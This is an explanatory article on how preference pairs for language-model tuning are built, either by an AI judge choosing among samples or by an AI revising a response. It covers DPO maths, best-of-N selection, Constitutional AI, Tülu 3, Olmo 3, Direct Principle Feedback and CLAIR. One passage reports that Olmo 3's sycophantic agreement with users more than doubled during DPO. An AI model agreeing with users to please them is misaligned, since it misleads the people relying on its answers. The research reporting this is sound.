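# Preference pairs chosen by an AI judge and preference pairs made by revision

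## What a preference pair is and how a model is trained on it

In preference tuning, developers train a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer in each pair marked. This stage comes after pretraining, which produces a model that continues text, and usually after instruction tuning, which teaches the model to reply to requests. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that preference tuning mostly contributes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability. In early work, human annotators chose the better answer. Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for the simpler training methods now rely on a frontier model to rate other models' outputs.

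An AI system can supply preference data by rating answers. It can also rewrite an answer and pair the original with the rewrite.

### The pair and the models that make it

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It is written as a triple $(x, y_c, y_r)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected response. The triple records only which response is better, so both may be excellent or both may be poor.

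Three models can have a hand in a pair. The target model is the one that developers want to train. A judge compares or scores responses that it did not have to write. A reviser takes a given response and rewrites it to improve it. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, put the two recipes side by side. Writing $M$ for the target model, the judge's recipe is

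$$y_1, y_2 = M(x), M(x) \qquad (y_c, y_r) = \text{Judge}(x, y_1, y_2)$$

and the reviser's is

$$y_r = M(x) \qquad y_c = \text{Reviser}(x, y_r).$$

The first recipe produces a judge-selected pair, and the second produces a revision-based pair. In the second, the rewrite counts as chosen because it came later, and no step checks whether it is an improvement. One system can fill several of these roles. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo both to judge and to revise for a smaller target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

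To illustrate both recipes, suppose the prompt asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and who walked there, and that there are three answers.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Draft | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1968. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on its surface. |
| Revision | Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on its surface. |
| Second sample | The landing took place on 20 July 1969. Armstrong stepped out first and Aldrin followed him, while Michael Collins, the third member of the crew, stayed in orbit around the Moon. |

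The target model wrote the draft, which has the wrong year. A reviser changed only one digit to correct it. The target model wrote the second sample separately from the same prompt. That sample has the right year, but it is worded differently and is about twice as long. If a judge compares the draft with the second sample and detects the error, the judge-selected pair has the second sample as chosen and the draft as rejected. The revision-based pair also has the draft as rejected, but has the revision as chosen.

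### Fitting a reward model to pairs

The older use of pairs is to train a second model, the reward model, that gives any response a single number. A pair contains no numbers, so the method needs an assumption about how scores turn into preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that the chosen response wins is

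$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_c)}}{e^{r(x, y_c)} + e^{r(x, y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x, y_c)}$ gives the second form, which shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the chosen response a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

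Training maximises the probability of the observed verdicts by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))$ over all pairs. The loss for a pair is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3. When the rejected response leads, the loss is above 0.69 and grows with the lead.

Predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so the pairs cannot determine the scores' absolute level. Adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt changes no predicted preference, which means that a score on its own does not measure whether a response is good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions also lead to the same optimal model.

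Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the target model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the target model during training, treated as a probability distribution over responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from. This method uses the pairs only to train the reward model, which then scores new responses that the target model writes during training.

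### Training directly on pairs with DPO

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective just given and use the fact that its best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}.$$

The best model is thus the reference model with each response made more or less probable according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would take a sum over every possible response, which is out of the question in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, from the model to the reward. For any model $\pi$, let $\Delta_\pi(y)$ be the gap between its log-probability for a response and the reference model's:

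$$\Delta_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \, \big(\Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the model under training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

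$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - \beta \, \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big).$$

Each of the two terms inside is an implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log probability since training began. The reference model provides the starting log probability and never changes. Lambert notes that one can therefore compute its probabilities once for the whole dataset and store them, which halves the peak memory a simple implementation needs.

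The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let $\beta$ be 0.1. If the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. If the log-probability of the chosen response has instead fallen by 3 and that of the rejected response by 8, the difference and the loss are the same, although both responses are now less probable than before.

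The gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model's parameters, has two factors. One raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected response. The other is a weight, $\sigma$ applied to the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, which is large when the model orders the pair wrongly and shrinks as it learns the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate. Before the first step, the target and reference models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, whether the rejected response contains a glaring error or the judge could barely decide between the two.

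The role of $\beta$ is easiest to see in a result of Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They derive the model that minimises the DPO loss from the data alone, without assuming that Bradley-Terry holds:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ give the frequency of a response among the chosen and among the rejected. Take a response that turns up twice as often among the chosen. With $\beta$ at 0.5 its weight relative to the reference model grows by a factor of 4; with $\beta$ at 0.1 the factor is 1,024. A small $\beta$ lets the data pull the model far from where it began. The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, which real pairs are not, least of all when a reviser writes one with the other in front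 of it. As a guide to $\beta$ it still serves.

The reward model's loss depends on the difference between the two responses' scores, and DPO's loss depends on the difference between their changes in log-probability. Neither loss includes information about *which* feature of the chosen response led to its being chosen. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the signal in a preference dataset is essentially the difference between the two texts, including any differences that did not affect the choice.

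### On-policy and off-policy responses

Researchers call the model being trained a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A response is on-policy if the target model produced it and off-policy if something else did. In the Apollo example, the draft and the second sample are on-policy. The revision is off-policy if another model wrote it, even though it differs from the target model's draft by only one character.

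Definitions of an on-policy response differ in how recent the response must be. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues apply the term to responses that the target model wrote once, before training. A stricter definition requires responses from the current model at each point in training. Online AI feedback, described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), meets the stricter definition because the current model writes two responses at every iteration and a judge picks one. *Humanline* (2025) reports agreement in recent work that such online training can reach higher performance but requires more computation and is less stable.

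The DPO paper outlines the method for on-policy data, and its first step is to sample both responses from the reference model. For public datasets produced by a model that is unavailable, the paper recommends first training the reference model on the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

Whether on-policy pairs teach more seems to depend on the target model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on each kind of pair. The same preference model labeled both sets, so only the source of the responses differed. They measured the length-corrected win rate against reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from on-policy pairs and 3.1 from off-policy ones. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had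 previously had only supervised training, gained 5.6 points from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from off-policy ones. Phi-2, the smallest, lost 1.6 points with on-policy pairs and barely changed with off-policy ones. After one round of off-policy training, Zephyr also gained more from on-policy pairs (12.5 points) than from off-policy ones (3.0). Sun and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses from outside and later learns most from its own better responses. Three models, plus two more in additional experiments, are limited evidence for a general rule, but the results are enough to show that on-policy data isn't always better.

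Developers differ on whether preference pairs should include responses from the model being trained. Lambert reports that the work around Tülu 3, an open model released in November 2024, favoured including them. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, the chosen responses came from one outside model and the rejected responses from a much weaker one.

### Constitutional AI, where both kinds of pair began

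Selection by an AI judge and revision by an AI writer first appeared together, in the training procedure described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without collecting any human labels of harm. Instead, they wrote a "constitution" of short principles in plain language, 16 for each of the two training stages.

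In the first, supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful received 182,831 prompts that people or another model had written to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, it recommended an app. Bai and colleagues then instructed the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it wrote in its critique that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When instructed to rewrite the answer in light of the critique, it advised against the break-in. The model repeated this cycle four times per prompt, with a principle drawn at random each time. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. Each original answer and its revision could form a preference pair, but this stage did not use the originals as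 examples of what to avoid.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the newly trained model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Bai and colleagues gave both to a separate feedback model as options in a multiple-choice question, together with a principle such as a request to choose the less harmful one. They used the probability it assigned to each option as a soft label, whereas standard DPO uses a hard label that records only which response was preferred. They trained a preference model, their name for a reward model, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for training the assistant.

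Crowdworkers judged the model from the second stage clearly more harmless than the model from the first. This is not evidence that selection works better than revision, because the second stage built on the first stage's model. Bai and colleagues meant the stages to do different jobs. Revision got the model to give roughly the kind of answers they wanted, which shortened the reinforcement learning, and selection refined those answers.

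Later work used only parts of the procedure. Some groups, including the developers of Zephyr, dropped critique and revision and kept only the ranking of sampled responses. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) skipped the ranking and used the responses before and after revision as preference pairs for DPO. They wanted to teach a model to avoid whatever topic its instructions named, and they chose revision because it let them control how the two responses in each pair differed. Huang and colleagues, replicating Constitutional AI at about the same time, also ran DPO on answers from before and after revision.

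## How pairs are made when an AI judge chooses among samples

Developers usually sample more than two responses per prompt, have the judge assess all of them, and keep one as chosen and one as rejected. They have to decide which models to sample from, how the judge assesses the responses, and which two go into the pair.

### The procedure

Developers sample $N$ responses to each prompt in a set. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, above zero, because at zero the model would give much the same response every time.

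The judge can then compare the responses in pairs. Language models' verdicts can depend on which response comes first, so a careful developer runs each comparison in both orders and treats the pair as a tie if the verdicts disagree. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. Four responses form 6 pairs and need 12 comparisons, while 16 responses form 120 pairs and need 240.

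Alternatively, the judge reads one response at a time and gives it a score. Sixteen responses then need only 16 calls, and there is no order to correct for. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this method also produced better training data. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged four responses per prompt, either singly on a scale from 0 to 9 or in pairs, with the results averaged over both orders. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of verdicts. It averaged 43.5 points on five benchmarks after training on single scores and 41.5 after training on pairwise judgments, compared with 34.0 before training. Elaborate instructions didn't help, as pairwise judging with explanations and detailed grading guidelines for each task gave 40.3. Averaging five randomly sampled scores per response also did worse than taking one score at temperature zero.

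Some pipelines put all the candidates into a single query. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) did this with six responses in a fixed order. This requires fewer calls, but it doesn't remove any effect a response's position has on its score.

The last step turns scores into pairs. Suppose four responses score 9, 7, 7 and 3. One rule pairs the highest with the lowest, here 9 with 3. Another pairs the highest with a random lower-scoring response, which is more likely to be a 7 than the 3. A third keeps every pair with a gap of at least 2, which here gives five pairs from one prompt. None of these rules pairs the two 7s, because the judge scored them equally and a random label would only add noise.

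*BEACON* (2025), a study of when to stop sampling, includes an example of the first rule. A reward model scored 16 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. They dropped a prompt if all 16 responses had the same score.

### Samples from the target model and from other models

UltraFeedback is a 2023 dataset that many later projects copied. Tsai and colleagues describe it as having 63,967 prompts, each with four responses from a pool of 17 models that includes Falcon-40B-Instruct, Bard and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, Zephyr's developers took the top-scoring response as chosen and one of the other three as rejected, then trained Zephyr on these pairs with DPO. Every pair was off-policy because Zephyr did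 not exist when the models in the pool wrote the responses.

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the target model both writes and judges the responses. Each round starts with new responses from the model trained in the previous round. Using one model for both jobs removes the need for a separate judge, but gaps in the model's knowledge then affect both its responses and its judgments. A model that has learned the wrong year for Apollo 11 will tend to write that year and score it as correct.

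A pool of models offers variety, including responses better than any the target model would write, while samples from the target model contain the mistakes it makes. He and colleagues tested mixtures of the two on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the supervised version of Tülu 3. Pairs with one response from the target model and one from another model scored 1.4 points higher than pairs from other models alone and 2.6 points higher than pairs from the target model alone.

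That advantage disappeared when the target model's responses were always on the same side of the pair. The model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when its responses were sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. The average was 23.4 when the researchers used only its high-scoring responses as chosen and other models' low-scoring ones as rejected. With the roles reversed, it was 15.9, slightly below the model's 16.9 before preference training. He and colleagues suspect that the model learned surface patterns that distinguish its own writing from other models'. The result matters for revision too, because when another model revises the target model's drafts, the target model's text is always the rejected response. A light revision, however, leaves far fewer differences of style for training to pick up.

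Tsai and colleagues found a large benefit from adding one strong response from another model. For each prompt, they took five samples from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a sixth response from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scored all six. Without the GPT-4o responses, the length-corrected win rate was 6 to 10 points lower. But GPT-4o was also the judge in the final evaluation, and may have favoured a model trained on text like its own.

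### What the best of N samples is worth

A simple model shows how much selection can achieve. Suppose that the quality of the target model's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution, and measure quality in standard deviations from the mean. With two samples $a$ and $b$, the better one has quality

$$\max(a, b) = \frac{a + b}{2} + \frac{|a - b|}{2}.$$

The first term averages zero. The difference $a - b$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and its absolute value averages $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 1.13. Half of that is 0.56, so the better of two samples lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. For $N$ samples the average is

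$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{N-1} \, dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a sample falls below $z$. Any of the $N$ samples can be the best, and if it has quality $z$, the other $N - 1$ must all fall below $z$.

This assumes a judge that always finds the best response. For an imperfect judge, let $S$ be its score, also in standard deviations, and let $r$ be the correlation between score and quality. If the two are jointly normal, then

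$$Q = r S + \sqrt{1 - r^2} \, \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ is quality and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages zero and is independent of the score. The response with the highest score has an average score of $m_N$. Choosing it does nothing to the noise, so its average quality is $r \, m_N$. With $r = 0.6$ and four samples, that is $0.6 \times 1.03 = 0.62$.

| Samples | Quality of the chosen response, perfect judge | Quality of the chosen response, $r = 0.6$ | Gain from the last doubling, $r = 0.6$ |
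|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.21 |

Each doubling of the number of samples requires twice as many additional samples as the previous doubling and improves the chosen response by less. A better judge can substitute for more samples. At $r = 0.6$, going from four samples to eight raises the quality of the chosen response from 0.62 to 0.85, and a judge with $r = 0.83$ would reach 0.85 with four.

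The judge's score also overstates the quality of the chosen response, and the error grows with $N$. At $r = 0.6$, the chosen response's score exceeds its quality by an average of 0.41 standard deviations with four samples and 1.10 with 200. Drawing more samples yields better responses, but also more that the judge overrates.

The average gap between the chosen and rejected responses also depends on how the rejected one is picked. By symmetry, the lowest-scoring of four responses has an average score of −1.03, so the gap between highest and lowest is 2.06 in score and 1.24 in quality. If the rejected response is instead picked at random from the three below the top one, which average −0.34, the gaps are 1.37 and 0.82. Picking the lowest therefore makes the average gap 50% larger, with no extra samples or calls to the judge.

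All these figures are in standard deviations of the quality of the target model's own responses. If its responses to a prompt are nearly alike, one standard deviation is a small improvement and the best of 16 is little better than the first. Selection is also limited by how often the model produces a right answer. If 5% of its responses give the right year for Apollo 11, four samples will include a right answer 19% of the time and 16 samples 56% of the time. If the model never gives the right year, the chosen response won't have it, however many samples are drawn.

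### Which two responses to pair

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that pairing the highest score with the lowest did not work better as the number of samples grew. Under the model just described, it should have, since the chosen response improves and the gap widens. They took two models with only supervised training and two finished instruct models, sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and scored them with a reward model. Results after DPO stalled or fell as samples increased, most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

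To find out why, they fitted a normal curve to each prompt's 200 scores and picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of the four models on all 21 possible pairings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest gave a length-corrected win rate of 43.1%. Replacing the lowest with the response nearest to two standard deviations below the mean raised the rate to 48.1%. This change improved all four models, though one gained less than a point.

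Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct the exact position hardly mattered except at the extremes, where results were clearly worse. With the highest-scoring response as chosen, a rejected response one standard deviation below the mean gave 47.8%, and one at the mean gave 47.7%. When the two responses were close together near the top of the range, the result fell as low as 25.9%. The researchers suggest that rejecting the lowest-scoring response causes overfitting, because training on highest-against-lowest pairs reached the lowest loss of the six datasets they tracked but did not produce the best model.

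To address this in practice, they take the highest-scoring of all $N$ samples as chosen and the lowest-scoring of five random samples as rejected. Results then mostly improved with more samples, but the gain was small for the extra sampling. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 samples per prompt, while earlier work had reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples.

He and colleagues also found that moderate gaps worked best, using scores from 0 to 9. Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 beat pairs with a gap of 1 by 1.3 points and pairs with a gap of 4 or more by 5.4 points. With a gap of 4 or more, the rejected response can score at most 5, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of gap size from that of response quality. In a separate test that held the distribution of gaps fixed, pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.4 points.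 When the researchers added their improvements one after another, moderate gaps contributed 0.5 points and high-scoring chosen responses contributed 1.4.

Tsai and colleagues found less sensitivity to either choice. Changing the minimum gap from 1 to 5 on a 0-to-6 scale moved the length-corrected win rate by at most 2.4 points, and changing the number of samples from 1 to 7 moved it by at most 2.1. The GPT-4o response was always among the candidates, which may be why more samples from the target model added little. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

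These experiments give reasons to avoid near-ties and the very lowest-scored responses in a large sample. They don't show which gap in between is best, and a gap of 2 on one judge's scale may not be equivalent to a gap of 2 on another's.

Forming more pairs from the same responses is no substitute for more prompts. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, by combining its four responses per prompt in more ways, left average performance about the same. Elaborate strategies for picking pairs may not be worth the effort either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares such strategies for online DPO under a fixed labeling budget and concludes that random selection is hard to improve on.

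A judge that reliably finds the best response may still produce poor pairs, because the rejected response comes from further down its ranking. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows this with two scoring rules, one that applied a hard requirement as a gate and one that added up the parts of the score. Each rule was used to select 4,000 pairs from the same pool of responses for the same base model. After DPO, the model trained on the gated pairs hit the target in 31% of its responses, compared with 13% for the model trained on the summed-score pairs. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the two rules gave nearly the same training signal and the models performed similarly.

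### What recent open recipes do

Tülu 3 follows UltraFeedback closely. For each prompt, its developers picked four models at random from a pool and sampled a response from each. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as UltraFeedback. The response with the highest mean score became the chosen one, and a random response with a lower mean became the rejected one. For some prompts, the developers made sure one response came from the supervised version of Tülu 3. The final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs.

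The choice of judge made little difference when the developers had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses and trained on each set of labels. Average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues found a larger difference when they replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B, which kept 62% of the gain in length-corrected win rate, again measured with GPT-4o as evaluator.

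*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 and proposes a cheaper method that uses no judge. A small model writes every chosen response and an even smaller one writes every rejected response, on the assumption that the larger model's response is usually better. The method labels each pair by model size alone, without checking which response is better.

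According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's developers made 125,000 pairs for the instruct version by model size, preferring Qwen3-32B's responses to Qwen3-0.6B's, and another 125,000 with a GPT judge. They added 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations.

The judged pairs brought no improvement at first. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers reused the pipeline from their previous model, but replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge and used stronger models to write the responses. The average over nine benchmarks was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data. The AlpacaEval score rose by 12 points, but scores for general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following fell. The developers attribute this to the new models all being so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. In terms of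 the normal model, this means the spread had shrunk, and a better judge can't restore it.

Olmo 3's developers therefore made the rejected responses worse. Including some responses from weak models in every set raised the average to 56.3, and rejecting the lowest-scoring response raised it to 57.4. Xiao and colleagues got better results when they didn't reject the lowest-scoring response, but they were choosing from 200 samples from one model, while Olmo 3's developers had a small set of responses, most of them from strong models. Both results are consistent with the idea that pairs work best when the contrast is clear but not extreme.

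Olmo 3's developers also found that judged pairs and model-size pairs improved different skills, and that using both worked better than using either alone. In both kinds, the preferred response tended to be longer, so for the conversational data the developers kept only pairs whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the model-size pairs alone.

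## How pairs are made by revising a response

A judge can only choose among responses that already exist, but a reviser can add what all of them lack, such as the correct year of the Apollo 11 landing. Revision can therefore produce a chosen response that is better than anything the target model would write. It also makes the pair depend on how well the reviser writes.

### The procedure

Revision starts from a single response, whereas selection needs at least two. The target model usually writes this response, though some developers have another model write a deliberately flawed one.

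An optional next step is a critique like those in Constitutional AI. For the Apollo 11 draft, the critique might be that the landing took place in 1969. Developers leave the critique out of the finished pair.

Writing a useful critique can be harder than rewriting. *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions* (2024) used open models that held conversations with themselves under a set of principles. When a model broke a principle, the conversation ended and a model rewrote the last turn in response to a critique. The open models, which included Mistral Large and DBRX-Instruct, couldn't produce stable critiques of their own conversations, so GPT-4 wrote the critiques and the open models did the rewriting.

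The reviser then receives the prompt, the response and any critique, and writes a complete new version. Revising usually takes more generated text than judging, because a judge can output a single number.

Finally, developers filter the revisions. They may discard a revision that is in the wrong format, differs too much in length from the original, or still contains the fault. They pair each remaining revision with its original and mark the revision as chosen, although some of these revisions are no better than the originals.

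### The main design choices

A pair can correct only the mistakes in the original response. If a model other than the target model wrote that response, it may contain mistakes that the target model would never have made.

The reviser can be the target model or a stronger one. In Constitutional AI, the model revised its own answers. Self-revision works for faults that the model can identify when prompted, such as advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi, but not for a wrong date when the model can't produce the right one. A stronger reviser can supply the right date, but training may then reward the reviser's style along with the correction.

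Developers can limit this by telling the reviser to change as little as possible. That instruction works well for a draft with one wrong digit, but much less well for a mathematical solution that takes the wrong approach from the first line, because the reviser has to replace nearly all of it or leave it wrong.

They also have to decide what the reviser should improve. A narrow instruction, such as removing every mention of a topic, is easy to follow, and a program can check the result. An instruction to make a response clearer covers more kinds of fault, but it permits many more changes, and there is no simple test of the result.

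Because the instruction is ordinary text, developers can replace it without collecting new labels. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (Huang et al., 2024) replicates Constitutional AI with prompts from a public Anthropic dataset that contains many attempts to provoke harmful answers. Huang and colleagues used Anthropic's principles and also altered those principles to produce a model that imitates Grok, xAI's assistant.

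Hugging Face trained one of this project's models, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, with DPO on the harmlessness pairs together with UltraFeedback's judge-selected pairs. On the evaluation set, the model gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward in 67% of pairs. The average implicit reward was −9.9 for chosen responses and −14.5 for rejected ones, so both had become less probable during training. Because the training data mixed the two kinds of pair, these figures don't show what the revisions contributed.

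### Direct Principle Feedback

Castricato and colleagues call their use of revisions Direct Principle Feedback. They applied it to the Pink Elephant Problem, which they named after how hard it is for people not to think of a pink elephant when told not to. A chatbot's instructions name a topic it must avoid, the Pink Elephant, and a related topic it should discuss instead, the Grey Elephant. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might have instructions not to bring up American ones. Developers choose the topic to avoid after training, so the model has to learn to follow the instruction even for topics that were not in its training examples.

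Castricato and colleagues generated all of their training conversations:

1. GPT-4 listed 200 everyday topics, which the researchers filtered by hand. It then proposed about 2,500 pairs of close alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, and the researchers checked these too.
2. StableBeluga2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, wrote conversations that began with the permitted topic and ended with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden one. Its first attempts were not fluent or realistic enough, so the researchers had it plan each conversation first and then deleted the plan.
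3. The same model wrote a critique of the chatbot's last turn. It then rewrote that turn to remove the forbidden topic and return to the permitted one. When the plan was still in view, the revisions tended to keep the forbidden topic, presumably because the plan called for it.
4. The researchers cut each conversation at the chatbot's first mention of the forbidden topic. They discarded it if the chatbot had still mentioned the topic before the last turn, if the original last turn didn't mention it or if the revised one did. To detect mentions, they used measures of spelling distance and of similarity in meaning.

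The resulting dataset had 162,000 conversations in 29 subject areas. Producing it took about 2,000 hours of computation on A100 chips, plus 20,000 to 30,000 hours for prototyping. The filter replaces much of what a judge would do, because it keeps a pair only if the original breaks the instruction and the revision obeys it, apart from errors in detecting mentions. That makes the label reliable for this one property, but the filter doesn't test whether the revised turn is helpful or true.

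Castricato and colleagues trained two OpenHermes models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on the pairs. Both models had already had supervised training, and neither had written any of the responses, so all the pairs were off-policy. They ran DPO for one pass through the data and set $\beta$ to 0.5, a high value, to limit changes in the models' other behaviour. Two more passes added little. On validation data, the 7-billion-parameter model avoided the topic in 65.6% of cases before DPO, 80.2% after one pass and 82.8% after three.

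The researchers held out 2% of the data for testing, with pairs of topics that did not appear in training. Each model wrote the final turn of conversations designed to draw out the forbidden topic, and GPT-4 decided whether the response mentioned it. Two of the researchers labeled 200 responses without seeing GPT-4's answers and agreed with it on 98.5% and 94.5% of them.

| Model | Mentions the topic, no instruction | Mentions the topic, told to avoid it |
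|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the instruction had no useful effect on either OpenHermes model. After training, the instruction cut the 13-billion-parameter model's mentions of the topic by more than half, almost to GPT-4's level. Without the instruction, the trained models mentioned the topic as often as before, so they had learned to follow the instruction and hadn't simply become evasive. Their general abilities changed little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the smaller model's score rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the larger one's fell from 6.28 to 6.09.

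None of the baselines was trained on judge-ranked pairs. Castricato and colleagues compared their models with the untrained versions and with two finished chat models, all of which received the same instruction. They also tried a different training method, ILQL, but couldn't get it to work. The experiment thus shows that training on revisions works for this task, but not that it works better than training on judge-ranked pairs.

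Selection would have given the researchers less control over the pairs, but it would probably have produced many usable ones. OpenHermes-13B broke the instruction 34% of the time. If that rate were the same for every conversation, two independent samples would include one violation and one success in 45% of cases ($2 \times 0.34 \times 0.66$). The true share is lower because some conversations make a mention much more likely than others, but a judge would still have had a clear choice in many cases.

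### CLAIR

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) to make pairs that differ in little besides what makes one response better. The target model $M$, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4-turbo revised the answers. Unlike in Direct Principle Feedback, the rejected responses were thus ordinary attempts by the target model, with whatever faults they had.

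D'Oosterlinck and colleagues told GPT-4-turbo to act as a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer". It was to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that it didn't correct. It first had to reason step by step about what to improve, which served as a critique, and then write the corrected answer. They also told it not to reveal in the answer that it was a correction. Otherwise, phrases such as "in this corrected version" would appear only in chosen responses, and the target model would learn to write them.

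The judge in the comparison received nearly the same instructions. Like the reviser, it was told to act as a teacher and reason first, but its task was to pick the clearer, more correct and more engaging of two answers. Because both models were given the same criteria, a difference in results is less likely to come from the criteria.

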